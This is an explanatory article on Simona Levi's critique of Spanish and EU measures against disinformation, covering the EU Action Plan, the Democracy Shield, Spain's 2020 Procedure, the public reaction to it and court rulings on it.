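# Simona Levi's criticism of state measures against disinformation in Spain and the EU

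## What did Spain and the EU set up against disinformation, and who is Simona Levi?

Simona Levi is a theatre director and digital-rights activist in Barcelona. She argues that governments fight disinformation by restricting the public while sparing the largest producers of disinformation, which she says include governments themselves. She developed this argument while the European Union was building a common policy around an action plan from December 2018. Spain followed in October 2020 with a national procedure under which ministries, the intelligence service and the government's communication office watch for disinformation campaigns and decide how to respond. Levi instead wants a law that would make those who pay for mass information, or issue it from an institution, responsible for checking it.

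### Simona Levi and Xnet

Levi comes from Turin and has lived in Barcelona since 1990. In 2008 she co-founded Xnet, an activist organisation for digital rights and democracy. It began as eXgae and advised artists on copyright and on how to manage without Spain's royalty-collecting societies. The group changed its name after the largest of those societies objected to it in 2010. Its work has since expanded to online free expression, whistleblower protection and fighting corruption.

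Levi became widely known for her work against corruption. In May 2012 Xnet launched 15MpaRato, a citizens' platform that grew out of the 15M protest movement. The platform sued Rodrigo Rato and other former managers of Bankia, a large bank that the Spanish state had bailed out. Rato had earlier been Spain's economy minister and head of the International Monetary Fund. An anonymous source then passed on more than 8,000 emails from the inbox of Miguel Blesa, a former president of the savings bank Caja Madrid. The emails exposed the "black cards", undeclared company credit cards for people close to the bank. Courts convicted 65 politicians and bankers over the cards, and 15 of them, including Rato, went to prison, according to *Simona Levi* (2025), Xnet's own biography of her. Those convictions did not concern the management of Bankia. Levi later made a play out of 447 of the emails.

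Since 2018 Levi has co-directed a postgraduate course in technopolitics and digital rights, first at Pompeu Fabra University and then at the University of Barcelona. In the same period she directed #FakeYou, Xnet's research project on disinformation. The book of that name appeared in 2019, a year before the Spanish procedure. Its subtitle lists governments, political parties, mass media, corporations and great fortunes as monopolists of manipulation. In 2020 Xnet published its model law, draft legislation that grew out of the project. The updated English edition of the book appeared in 2024.

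Levi also works for the kind of institution she criticises. She belonged to the group that advised Spain's State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence on a Charter of Digital Rights. The State Secretariat is also a member of the body that assesses suspected disinformation campaigns in Spain. Levi sits on a working group on European digital sovereignty at the Ministry for Digital Transformation, and she has advised the Catalan government on whistleblower protection and assessed funding applications for the European Commission. In 2021 the EU's Publications Office published her report on a "sovereign and democratic" digitalisation of Europe, which the president of the European Parliament, David Sassoli, had requested. She was also second on the list of the X Party, an offshoot of 15M, in the 2014 European elections.

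### What the EU means by disinformation

The EU and Spain use the same definition of disinformation, which the European Commission adopted in April 2018. The Commission's *Action Plan against Disinformation* (2018) defines it as verifiably false or misleading information that is created, presented and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public intentionally, and that may cause public harm. The definition therefore includes stories that a website owner invents purely for advertising income, and it does not require proof that harm has occurred. Public harm covers threats to democratic processes and to goods such as health, the environment and security.

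The Commission's definition of disinformation excludes honest mistakes, satire, parody and clearly identified partisan news and comment. The plan covers only legal content; illegal content, such as incitement to hatred, falls under other rules. When the Spanish government adopted the definition in 2020, it copied the core sentence and the examples of harm but left out the list of exclusions.

The European Commission distinguishes misinformation from disinformation largely by intent. In *La lucha contra la desinformación acerca de la COVID-19* (2020), a communication from the first months of the pandemic, it classes false content that people unknowingly share with friends and family as misinformation, to be countered with rebuttal and media literacy. The same content is disinformation when it is spread to deceive, cause public harm or make money. In that case, the Commission also wants governments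 to act.

### From the Action Plan to the Democracy Shield

The Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs presented the EU Action Plan on 5 December 2018, less than six months before the European Parliament elections. They described Russian disinformation as the greatest threat to the Union. They also cited reports that more than 30 countries used disinformation and influence operations, some within their own borders. They called the use of disinformation by actors inside member states a growing concern.

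Their plan had four parts. First, the EU would strengthen its own analysis. Its strategic communication budget was due to rise from €1.9 million in 2018 to €5 million in 2019, and it would add 50 to 55 staff over two years. Second, member states and EU institutions would warn each other and respond together. Third, online platforms would carry out a voluntary Code of Practice, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and others had signed that autumn. They were to check who paid for political advertising, close fake accounts and label bots, and the Commission kept the option of regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. The fourth part was to build public resilience through media literacy, independent fact-checkers and support for journalism.

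The Rapid Alert System belongs to the second part. Its designers reasoned that the first hours after a false story appears matter most. Each member state names a contact point, ideally in a strategic communications department, which sends and receives warnings about campaigns in real time and passes them to other national authorities. States can compare what they have seen, agree on who is behind a campaign and coordinate a response. Platforms are supposed to give the contact points relevant information, especially around elections. The system started in March 2019, according to *Action Plan against Disinformation* (2019), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

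The next step was the European Democracy Action Plan, which the European Parliament (2025) dates to 3 December 2020. Two months earlier, the Spanish government had drawn on the Commission's announcements to describe the plan's three aims: secure and fair elections, stronger free expression and media pluralism, and a coherent approach to disinformation.

The current framework is the European Democracy Shield. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed it in July 2024, and the Commission and the High Representative published it on 12 November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield (EDS)*, the Shield is a programme of actions to be rolled out by 2027, not a law, although it builds on binding rules such as the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Its headings cover a new European Centre for Democratic Resilience, the integrity of the information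 space, institutions, free elections and free media, and the resilience of society.

The Centre is the most concrete part so far. It began work on 24 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *The new European Centre for Democratic Resilience starts its work* (2026). By 19 November, all 27 member states, including Spain, were on the membership list in the European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience*. The Centre is a place for governments and EU institutions to exchange expertise, improve early warning and coordinate. Civil-society groups, researchers, fact-checkers and media organisations can apply until 17 January 2027 to join a platform that advises it.

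In June 2026 the European Parliament's special committee on the Shield called for binding tools and for a Centre with a legal mandate and its own budget, according to Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026). The full Parliament approved the committee's report on 15 September by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions. According to RTP's *Escudo Europeu da Democracia* (2026), MEPs also want participation in the Centre to be compulsory for every member state and subject to parliamentary control. The committee's report is a recommendation and does not change the Centre's powers.

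### Spain's 2020 Procedure

Spain's National Security Council, the government committee that assists the prime minister on security policy, approved the 2020 Procedure on 6 October 2020. The official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, published it a month later as an annex to *Orden PCM/1030/2020* (2020). The text is a few pages long and updates an earlier procedure. The government justified it by citing EU requirements, the pandemic and opinion surveys in which 88% of respondents considered disinformation a problem in Spain and 66% said they came across false or distorted information at least once a week.

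Its stated purposes include making the origin and spread of disinformation more transparent and evaluating its content. The government also wanted to encourage truthful, complete and timely information from checked sources in the media and the public administration. Most of the text, though, sets out who does what.

At the centre stands the State Secretariat for Communication, the office that coordinates the government's information policy and its public communication in a crisis. It is Spain's single contact point with the EU on disinformation. It also coordinates the Permanent Commission, the interministerial body that assesses suspected campaigns. The director of the Department of National Security, which belongs to the prime minister's office, normally chairs that body. The other members are:

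- the National Intelligence Centre, Spain's intelligence service, from the Ministry of Defence;
- the coordination and studies office of the State Secretariat for Security, from the Interior Ministry;
- the Foreign Ministry's directorate for communication and public diplomacy;
- the State Secretariat for digital affairs and artificial intelligence, from the Economy Ministry.

The Permanent Commission ranks below the Situation Committee, which handles crises within the national security system, and the National Security Council. The authorities may ask media companies, platforms, universities and NGOs for help, and the Permanent Commission can invite them as experts, along with officials from regional and local government. The Commission is also responsible for drafting a national strategy against disinformation for the Council to consider.

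The Procedure sorts the work into four levels. To see how they fit together, suppose that a forged letter from the health ministry starts to circulate in messaging groups in Zaragoza, claiming that the city's tap water is contaminated and officials are hiding it. Several websites copy the letter and earn money from the visits.

**Level 1** is monitoring. The six bodies of the Permanent Commission watch for campaigns, warn each other, investigate the likely origin and purpose, and track how the material spreads. In the Zaragoza case, an intelligence analyst might notice the letter first. Colleagues would trace the earliest copies and check the Rapid Alert System for similar forgeries in other countries. They could ask a platform or a fact-checker for help, though the Procedure sets no penalty for refusing. The ministry named on the letter could publicly deny it, since replies at this level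 come from the body responsible for the subject or one that the State Secretariat for Communication designates. Officials then close the case or escalate it. That decision is part of Level 1, but the Procedure does not assign it to one body.

If they send it up, **Level 2** begins and the Permanent Commission meets. Its members assess the alert, estimate its consequences and help to prepare proposals, including "possible mitigation measures" that the text does not specify. They might invite a water engineer from the city council. The director of the Department of National Security can set up a special coordination cell. The State Secretariat for Communication leads the coordination between ministries, and the Permanent Commission's first listed task is to support that office's decisions. Depending on the nature of the disinformation campaign, the State Secretariat can run a public information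 campaign, for example with laboratory results for Zaragoza's water, or the case can go higher. Again the text assigns this choice to the level, not to a named official. At this point Spain can also share its reports with other member states through the Rapid Alert System.

Suppose the rumour keeps growing, shops run out of bottled water and similar letters turn up in other cities. At **Level 3**, the State Secretariat for Communication informs the political leadership and the Situation Committee takes over. The Committee follows and evaluates the alert, or sets the line for an agreed public statement. The annex provides for a strategic communication campaign and for "measures" within a framework for a joint response, but again doesn't list them. The Committee decides which other offices or EU agencies to bring in.

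The text explicitly provides for surveillance of the campaign, analysis, information exchange and public communication. No level includes a power to delete the letter, block the websites or fine the people who forwarded it.

**Level 4** covers the political response when Spain publicly attributes a campaign to a foreign state. If investigators traced the letters to another government and Spain said so publicly, the National Security Council would coordinate the response, with procedures for sharing classified information and a further communication campaign. The text doesn't specify what else the response might include or who makes the attribution. If the forger turned out to be a Spaniard with a few websites and an advertising account, the case wouldn't meet the condition for Level 4 and would stay with the Situation Committee.

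## Why does Levi say these measures threaten free expression?

Levi argues that most disinformation comes from governments, parties and the media they pay, so rules for ordinary internet users restrict the wrong people and leave the main producers alone. She and her colleagues made this argument in March 2019, and she was still making it in 2024.

### Who produces disinformation

In *#FakeYou*, Levi, Guixaró and colleagues (2019) name governments, political parties, mass media and large corporations as the major producers of false news throughout history. They don't think the public is more honest, since people enjoy information that supports what they already believe, though politicians enjoy it even more. But a false story does harm when it reaches a mass audience, and in their view it gets there because someone has invested money in spreading it and profits from the result, which ordinary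 people can't afford to do.

In *The fight against disinformation*, a later essay published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung after the 2021 Madrid regional election, Levi describes a business model in which Spanish media ask the communication directors of political parties for money. Some outlets also rely on institutional advertising, which every level of government buys. She cites research that found a correlation between this income and a submissive editorial line, including the spread of false information. The correlation alone doesn't show which came first, since a government may also prefer to advertise in papers that already support it.

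Brazil is one of the main cases in the 2019 report. During the first round of the presidential election that Jair Bolsonaro won, the fact-checkers at Agência Lupa examined 50 of the most-shared images on WhatsApp and found only four to be true. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that large companies had bought $3 million worth of mass WhatsApp messages supporting Bolsonaro. Levi's theory predicts this kind of paid operation. But she and her colleagues also report that supporters and volunteers ran WhatsApp groups for the campaign and denied being paid. If they were telling the truth, people without a budget can also spread a lot of false material, at least once a campaign is under way.

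Levi, the founder of Xnet, has since taken a harder line on this point. When the magazine La Marea asked her in September 2024 whether anyone could stop the hoaxes on WhatsApp and Telegram, she said yes, because all the hoaxes have funding. Her example was that summer's far-right riots in the United Kingdom. She said just ten accounts had produced the messages with the greatest impact and generated €19 million in advertising, a calculation she credited to an English group against online hate. The example supports her point about profit more than her claim that systemic disinformation leads back to political parties, since she named no party behind the ten accounts.

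### From blaming the internet to an "official truth"

According to Levi, governments and EU institutions present disinformation as a new problem that comes from the internet and foreign enemies. Her 2019 report opens with the example of a talk on disinformation and the European elections, given in Barcelona on 25 February that year by Ramón Valcárcel, a vice-president of the European Parliament from Spain's conservative Partido Popular. In Levi and her colleagues' hostile paraphrase, he blamed a foreign enemy and the evils of technology, offered no data on either, and concluded that the solution was to "regulate" free expression.

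They also reprint a 1672 proclamation in which Charles II of England forbade his subjects to spread false news or meddle in affairs of state. It covered talk in coffee-houses and threatened listeners who failed to report such talk within 24 hours. The proclamation fits Levi's view that false news is much older than the internet and that rulers have long used it as a reason to silence critics.

In the 2020 article *¿Contra la desinformación?*, Levi and Miriam Carles, a lawyer at Xnet, argue that European lawmakers attack the internet as if it were the only source of toxic disinformation, and try to limit what users can say while the real promoters go unpunished. Levi and Carles don't expect politicians to correct this unprompted, because rules that did so would reduce politicians' own power and influence.

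In this account, the restriction usually reaches users through a company. Lawmakers put the legal responsibility on online platforms, which then restrict what their users can say, often automatically, to protect their business and reduce their legal risk. Levi and Carles see this as an old bargain in which private companies police the public for the state and get more freedom for their business in return.

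Someone also has to decide what counts as false. Levi and colleagues warned in 2019 that letting a few people decide this, in a government body or a company, carries a very real risk for fundamental rights. They would rather not judge content at all. Levi and Carles likewise reject an "official truth" and a "Ministry of Truth". Spain's opposition later used "Ministry of Truth" against the 2020 Procedure. Levi and Carles don't mention the Procedure and used the phrase to describe what their own draft law would avoid.

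In her essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, Levi cites a Spanish study of 2,000 people in which six in ten said they could tell true news from false, but 86% failed to do so when tested. Only 5.8% said they checked information. Levi concludes that institutions expect people to verify what they read without giving them the tools, such as the sources and data behind a story. A government could use the same figures to argue that people need protection.

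A body that rules on truth could threaten free speech even if Levi is wrong about who produces most disinformation. That claim, even if correct, doesn't show that every government measure restricts users. Much of the 2020 Procedure consists of monitoring rumours and publicly denying them, which removes nothing from the internet. Besides arguing that governments lie, Levi needs to show that a measure changes what people can post or read before she can call it censorship.

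### The letter of 2 November 2020

On 2 November 2020, Levi made the argument on Xnet's behalf to the members of the European Parliament's new special committee on foreign interference and disinformation. In her *Letter to the EU special committee on foreign interference* (2020), she says that policies against disinformation "tend to blame the external enemy and not attack the internal problem". By the internal problem she means that a country's own institutions, its parties and their networks of "clients" are often the main producers of disinformation.

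Levi writes, "Naturally, we do not deny external interferences," but says that recognising these alone would divert attention from the solution. She asked the committee not to treat the internet and social media as a separate problem, because the most disruptive sources are institutional, such as parties and the media. She warned that repeating that mistake would seriously threaten civil liberties and democratic access to the internet.

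In the letter, Levi writes that domestic institutions are "often" the main producers of disinformation. This more cautious claim is much easier to defend than the one in her later essay, which traces all systemic disinformation to political parties and their structures of influence.

She was also partly right about the EU's priorities, because the Action Plan put Russia first, though it gave some attention to the domestic side.

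Levi's letter was not a reply to the 2020 Procedure. The government had already approved the text, but the Boletín Oficial del Estado published it three days after she wrote, and she doesn't mention it. She links to Xnet's model law, so that was already public and can't have been a response to the Procedure either.

Levi is not known to have commented on the 2020 Procedure itself. Euronews' *Spain divides opinion with strategy to combat online disinformation* (18 November 2020) quotes press organisations and politicians, but neither Levi nor Xnet. Her later essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung discusses Spain at length without mentioning the Procedure. Her view of it can therefore only be inferred from her general argument. According to Euronews, the justice minister, Juan Carlos Campo, told the Senate that the plan targeted disinformation campaigns from abroad. This fits her argument, since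 she had criticised that emphasis two weeks before. The first three levels of the Procedure, however, also apply to domestic campaigns.

### What the Twitter study found

For the 2019 report, Levi's team tried to find out how Spanish parties pay for influence. Parties with seats in parliament are funded mainly with public money, and the team wanted to know how much of it the largest ones spent on communication in the campaign for the 26 June 2016 general election. They compared the accounts on the website of the Court of Audit, which oversees public spending, with those on the parties' transparency pages. Both gave a single total under "Communication", without showing which companies or services the money had gone to.

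The team phoned and emailed the court and each party for the details, but they all refused, citing data protection law. When the names of some of the companies became public, the team contacted them too and got no answer. Levi considers the refusals legally wrong because, in her view, data protection does not justify withholding information about how public money is spent. In Fundació Irla's *Els governs aspiren a regular internet* (2024), a conversation with the Catalan politician Raül Romeva, she said that some people now use data protection to try to hide corruption.

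Without the spending records, the team turned to the parties' official Twitter accounts. They used data from Twitter's programming interface, shown on the website T-cracia, to track how the number of followers had grown before the campaign. Then they ran the accounts of the Partido Popular, the Socialists, Ciudadanos and Podemos through TwitterAudit, an online tool that estimates how many followers are fake. According to their report, a fake follower usually has no profile picture, follows many accounts, has few followers and has often never posted.

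Levi has given two different figures for the share of fake followers. The March 2019 report found signs of a considerable number of them on all the accounts, reaching 25% in some cases. Her later essay, citing the book, says the share of "automatic" followers is "more than 30 per cent" in some cases. She doesn't explain the difference, but the March report was a beta version that invited corrections, so the published book may contain a revised figure.

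Neither figure shows who paid for the followers, or whether anyone did. Levi and colleagues found a seller offering a million Twitter followers for €3,500, or €4,200 for Spanish-speaking ones, with no proof of identity required. A party could have placed such an order, but so could a supporter or a rival hoping to embarrass it. The researchers give no comparison with other popular accounts, such as football clubs or newspapers, so it is hard to say whether 25% was unusual. They also vouch for the accuracy of Botometer, but the results pictured in the report come from a different tool, TwitterAudit.

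More fundamentally, having fake followers is different from spreading disinformation. Levi and colleagues themselves distinguish fake accounts that only inflate a follower count from those that post messages to manipulate a discussion. An account that never posts makes a party look popular but spreads no false story. The follower count is not evidence that a party lied to voters or that the followers changed anyone's vote.

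Levi accepts some of this. She calls inflated follower counts "anecdotal" in the field of disinformation and uses them as an example of how little control there is over democratic institutions. The refusals are better evidence of that than the follower counts, because the body that audits the parties would not tell citizens which companies had received public money.

She adds that the problem returned in the Madrid election of 2021. This time the analyst David Álvarez used the platforms' own disclosures to show that large sums had gone into social media campaigns, but the parties' other communication spending stayed hidden. This supports some platform regulation, because openness about political advertising exposed the parties' spending without restricting the public.

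### How much disinformation comes from abroad?

Levi accepts that foreign interference exists, so examples of it can't refute her, but they can help test her sense of proportion. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

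So foreign disinformation, which Levi and colleagues called "the Russians" in 2019 with some irony, is more than a story that politicians tell. The cases also blur her line between the external enemy and the internal problem, because a local outlet that prints an article by an invented journalist looks like a domestic source, and readers cannot know that the text came from Iran. If governments directed the two campaigns, they would fit her general view that states are major producers of disinformation, but not her advice to look mainly at home.

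OpenAI can only see what people do with its own products, though, and its findings don't include the share of disinformation that comes from abroad. Levi doesn't have that figure either. Her 2019 report collects examples from the United States, Mexico, Brazil and Spain. They are good evidence that parties and their allies pay for manipulation, but they can't show that these groups produce more of it than anyone else. According to Euronews, the campaign group Avaaz estimated that 9.6 million Spanish voters, a quarter of the total, received false information over WhatsApp before the April 2019 election, but that figure doesn't identify who wrote the messages. To test the claim that parties and their allies are "often the main producers", someone would have to trace a large sample of false stories in one country back to the people who first published and paid for them. Until then, the claim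 is a reasonable suspicion supported by good examples.

### Does regulating platforms lead to private censorship?

Levi and Carles made their claim about private censorship in 2020, two years before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. The act, which has applied to platforms in general since February 2024, does not make disinformation illegal. A platform is not liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it learns of them, and governments can't order it to monitor everything its users post. Both rules reduce the pressure that Levi describes.

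The act also gives users some protection against the platforms. Suppose a woman in Zaragoza posts the forged letter about the city's tap water to make fun of it, and a platform deletes her post as misleading. The platform must tell her which of its rules she broke and whether software made the decision. She has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the review to software alone. If she loses, she can go to court or to a certified independent body, though that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

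These safeguards mostly work after a post is deleted, and a post about an election is of little use if it is restored a week after the vote. Platforms also face less direct pressure. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they fail. They must weigh freedom of expression in the same assessment. Levi's worry still applies here, though, because a cautious company might decide that removing lawful but doubtful posts is the safest way to satisfy the Commission.

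The EU's voluntary disinformation code of 2018 became stricter in 2022 and has been a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act since July 2025. Companies still choose whether to sign, and X left in 2023. Independent auditors check whether the largest platforms that do sign keep their commitments. Several of these commitments concern money and fake accounts more than opinions, including one to cut off advertising income for disinformation. This is quite close to the approach Levi recommends, although the code places duties on platforms and advertising companies and not on the governments and parties she most wants to reach.

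Enforcement so far gives her claim limited support. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data, rather than false posts left online. Levi and Carles wrote that platform rules had "very clearly" led to cuts in free expression, but they gave no figures to support this. A useful test would compare how much lawful content platforms removed before and after a rule took effect.

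Levi doesn't reject the act. In the La Marea interview she said that it already bans websites from making visitors accept cookies to enter, and she welcomed this. She went further in her conversation with Romeva, calling for a ban on profiling people with their data and on recommendation algorithms trained to favour hateful content. She prefers to regulate business practices rather than speech. The ban on such algorithms would make that distinction harder to maintain, since a regulator would first have to decide which content is hateful.

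### Her position since 2024

In the subtitle of the 2024 English edition of *Fake You*, Levi tells readers to blame "the power", not the people or the internet. She calls the definition of disinformation a "diversionary manoeuvre" in one chapter and takes the European institutions as a case study in another. Xnet announced the edition on 1 January 2025 and presented it as a guide to blocking policies that use disinformation to curtail civil rights.

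In the Fundació Irla conversation of December 2024, Levi told Romeva that there is a deliberate effort to criminalise the internet. She said this suits those in power because a hypothetical misuse makes it easier to limit free expression. She compared the effort to early attacks on the printing press, including a Calvinist manifesto that warned of too much information. In her view, governments want to regulate the internet but don't dare question the role of the big technology companies.

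She did not make the same accusation about AI. Asked how to regulate it in a time of misleading news, she said she was entirely in favour of the technology, which could let everyone work less. She said governments should check whether AI companies obey existing laws before passing new ones. In her view they do not, because the big corporations already violate people's privacy. She wants AI with open code that outsiders can audit. A few months earlier, she had told La Marea that demonising a technology was insane, and that when people first made fire, someone must have warned that everything would burn.

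Her statements from 2026 are about platforms and AI more generally. In September the Commission proposed a minimum age for social networks, and the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, welcomed it (Muñoz, 2026, *Sánchez recuerda que España impulsó la edad mínima para redes sociales*). Two days later Levi told the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat that she wanted the EU's design changes for minors to apply to adults too. Although she is suspicious of controls on users, she also said that identification by zero-knowledge proof, which lets people prove they are old enough without revealing who they are, was a step in a good direction. In November she told Catalunya Metropolitana that AI has both risks and potential, and that the only answer is more democracy, with more people able to monitor AI, use it and decide on its limits.

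## Did the Spanish procedure let the government decide what is true?

Under the 2020 Procedure, government officials decide which stories count as disinformation and can publicly contradict them, but they can't delete a story or punish anyone for publishing it. Most of the argument since November 2020 has been about how much that limit matters.

### The reaction in November 2020

Pablo Casado, leader of the opposition Partido Popular, accused the prime minister of creating "an Orwellian Ministry of Truth". The Madrid Press Association accepted that the government wanted to fight disinformation, but said that someone independent of public authorities should do it, and saw a "clear risk" of the government acting as a censor. Reporters Without Borders questioned the government's powers of retaliation and asked it to publish data on the campaigns it had detected against Spain. Euronews reported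 that some analysts thought the reaction to the procedure was disproportionate.

The critics had some reason to be suspicious. In 2018 the deputy prime minister, Carmen Calvo, had announced that the government would regulate disinformation to protect collective goods against individual ones. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a constitutional lawyer who coordinated the legal team in the government's expert group on disinformation, recalls with relief in *Quién, cómo y qué regular (o no regular) frente a la desinformación* (2022) that nothing came of it. But Calvo was also the minister who signed the order of October 2020.

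Ministers then gave different accounts of what the order was for. The justice minister, Juan Carlos Campo, told the Senate that it targeted campaigns from abroad. He also said the government would not use it to decide what was true, close websites, withdraw broadcasting licences or jail journalists. The foreign minister, Arancha González Laya, described a much broader aim in a television interview reported by The Diplomat in Spain. She said she wanted to limit the falsehoods that radio, television and digital platforms could carry, because they distorted public debate and manipulated the population.

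Neither account matches the Procedure's text. Campo left out domestic campaigns, and González Laya described a goal that the Procedure gives officials no means to enforce, since it doesn't let them block a radio broadcast. Still, someone who heard only her interview could reasonably have expected media controls.

Two other opposition parties, Ciudadanos and Vox, said they would complain to the EU institutions. A spokesperson for the European Commission replied that it was monitoring the order, along with other measures Spain had taken during the pandemic's state of alarm. In February 2021 Commission vice-president Věra Jourová backed the order in a written answer to a Spanish MEP, saying it was in line with strengthening states' capacity to fight disinformation. The Commission had itself asked member states to strengthen that capacity in the EU Action Plan, so her answer is weak evidence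 about the risk to free expression.

### How narrowly does the text define disinformation?

The Commission's definition is fairly narrow as written, but it appears only in the Procedure's opening background section. The sections that assign the work, as published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, contain no instruction for officials to apply it. One stated objective is to define a method for identifying and analysing "disinformation events", but the published text contains no such method.

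The most detailed legal review of the order is ARTICLE 19's *Spain* (2021), by an international organisation that defends free expression. Its lawyers call the definition's phrase "verifiably false" entirely subjective unless someone specifies who does the verifying. They also point out that international law does not prohibit false statements as such. A state that wants to restrict speech must meet three conditions:

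- a law defines the restriction precisely enough for people to know what they may say;
- the aim is to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals;
- the restriction is necessary and proportionate, with a direct link between the speech and the threat.

The permitted aims do not include "public harm", the term in the Commission's definition, so ARTICLE 19 objects that officials might act against false stories that threaten none of those aims. Despite its complaint about vagueness, it also recommends that the order should not define disinformation at all. This follows from the first condition, under which limits on speech belong in a law and an administrative order should only organise the work of officials.

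Since the Procedure doesn't restrict speech directly, the vagueness matters most for what officials choose to monitor. The Department of National Security's yearly report, *Informe Anual de Seguridad Nacional 2025* (2026), shows how broad that monitoring has become. Its chapter on disinformation campaigns covers Russian operations and faked videos of asylum seekers in Poland, but also hostile anti-European messages and the promotion of "ultraconservative" ideas. Such messages and ideas are opinions, which can't be verifiably false.

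The same chapter discusses Torre-Pacheco, a town in Murcia where violence broke out in July 2025. The department says online activity about illegal immigration increased before the violence, and it calls this a "direct correlation". It publishes no figures and doesn't explain how it separated lies about immigrants from accurate news or lawful opinion. Even if the posts came first, that would not show that they caused the violence.

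### Who judges a case?

All six members of the Permanent Commission belong to the executive, so no judge, independent regulator or opposition politician sits on it. The State Secretariat for Communication, which runs the government's public messaging, also coordinates the body that assesses whether a story about the government is disinformation. The Madrid Press Association objected to this conflict of interest.

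In a summary of its analysis, ARTICLE 19 says that the authorities appear to have the final say on what is disinformation. It is also concerned that security bodies design, carry out and oversee the response. It accepts that state-led propaganda campaigns are especially dangerous, but asks why a rumour about public health or a minority should be a matter of national security. It wants health, electoral and human-rights institutions involved, and security bodies limited to cases that could seriously harm a specific national security interest.

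Outsiders take part only when officials invite them. The government set no criteria for choosing among them and gave none of them a right to be heard. ARTICLE 19 objects to this discretion. A ministry could consult only experts who already agreed with it and still comply fully with the Procedure.

Herce Maza, who teaches administrative law at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, criticises the order on broader grounds. He argues that official bodies or procedures for controlling harmful content online can conflict with fundamental rights integral to the internet. How far this applies to the 2020 Procedure depends on whether it lets officials control content.

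### Can anyone order removal or punishment?

The Spanish procedure included no means of restricting disinformation. ARTICLE 19 welcomed this, along with the government's preference for answering false stories publicly. It also approved of the Permanent Commission's tasks of supporting research and coordinating the authorities with civil society and companies.

The Supreme Court reached a similar view on 18 October 2021 in a ruling on challenges to the order. According to Cotino Hueso, the judges approved of the order's aims and held that the National Security Council had the legal authority to adopt such a coordinating instrument. They described the order as a rule "of structure or competence", which distributes work within the state, rather than a rule of conduct. They therefore found that it did not restrict or violate the rights to free expression and information in article 20 of the Constitution.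 Cotino Hueso writes that the court declared the challenge inadmissible, although the findings he quotes concern its substance.

The judges assessed a text, so their ruling doesn't cover how officials might apply it in a particular case. The ruling also didn't end the litigation. Confilegal, a legal news publisher, took the order and a Supreme Court judgment of the same date to the Constitutional Court in November 2021. The court's *Auto 133/2022, de 18 de octubre* (2022) accepted the withdrawal of a judge who had been indirectly involved in the matter professionally, but did not decide the appeal.

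The unspecified "mitigation measures" at Level 2 might still raise concern that the government could block websites. In a separate copyright case, *Sentencia 1231/2022, de 3 de octubre* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the administration cannot cut off access to a site with news or opinion without a court order, which the Constitution requires. Espaliú-Berdud sees such limits on administrative censorship and criminal punishment as part of the reason Spain has adopted only this one regulation against disinformation.

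Cotino Hueso was much more worried about a 2019 decree-law, which critics nicknamed the "digital decree", than about the 2020 Procedure. The decree let the government intervene in electronic communications networks and services for reasons of public or national security, and he thought it could be applied to disinformation. He said it began as a reaction to the political use of online networks in the Catalan independence movement. He considered it unconstitutional because its wording was cryptic and its judicial safeguards were inadequate. In 2022, there was a stronger case for calling the decree a censorship power than for calling the Procedure one.

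### Who oversees the officials?

Level 1 begins with "monitoring and surveillance". ARTICLE 19 warns that this lets several executive authorities examine online content and interactions without making clear how or why they select a campaign. The organization could not establish which technical tools they would use, or whether anyone had assessed the effect on privacy and free expression. It wants officials to monitor content only under independent oversight, and only when the content significantly threatens an aim that international law protects.

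The Procedure doesn't authorise officials to intercept private messages, for which the Constitution requires a court order. Public posts are less protected. The Procedure doesn't limit whose posts officials may collect or how long they may keep them. People might write less freely if they believe the intelligence service is reading their posts, though ARTICLE 19 offers no evidence that this has happened in Spain.

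A little more is now known about the tools. According to the Department of National Security, Spain's national research council is developing ways to detect coordinated bot networks early, and the Interior Ministry is working with private partners on monitoring tools. The department does not mention any assessment of the tools' effect on free expression.

Oversight of the Procedure is mostly internal. Officials are supposed to test the system in exercises and learn from them. Parliament has some role. The agenda in Cortes Generales (2021) shows the department's director appearing before the joint committee on national security that May to discuss disinformation. But the Procedure doesn't require anyone outside the executive to review individual cases.

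Cotino Hueso calls the order a positive first step and thinks a state needs bodies that can detect campaigns and respond to them. He would add regular public reports and a narrow reading of the exceptions in Spain's transparency law. He accepts some secrecy, since people who spread disinformation could use the details to avoid detection. But he argues that if citizens don't know what the state is doing, they can't challenge it and their rights can't be guaranteed.

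The government has been reluctant to be open about this area. It never published the March 2019 protocol that the 2020 Procedure replaced, so publishing the new text in the official gazette was an improvement. The transparency council also ordered the government to release the minutes of a March 2020 meeting of the National Security Council, which were classified as secret. The government challenged the order in court and won (Juzgado Central de lo Contencioso-Administrativo n.º 1, *Sentencia nº 7/2022*, 2022). The National Security Council also approved the Procedure, but the case was not about disinformation.

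### What have the Permanent Commission and the forum done?

Very little is public about the Permanent Commission's daily work. In a July 2022 reply to a transparency request, the prime minister's office referred to the order's annex, which lists the commission's members by office rather than by name (Presidencia del Gobierno, 2022).

Its best-documented task is the national strategy against disinformation, which the Procedure assigned to it in 2020. In December 2021 the government adopted a wider National Security Strategy that included plans for a strategy against disinformation. *La nueva Estrategia de Seguridad Nacional prevé un plan integral* (The Diplomat in Spain, 2021) reports that the government had largely agreed the text with the Partido Popular. The party had warned of a Ministry of Truth, but it was evidently willing to support some state action against disinformation.

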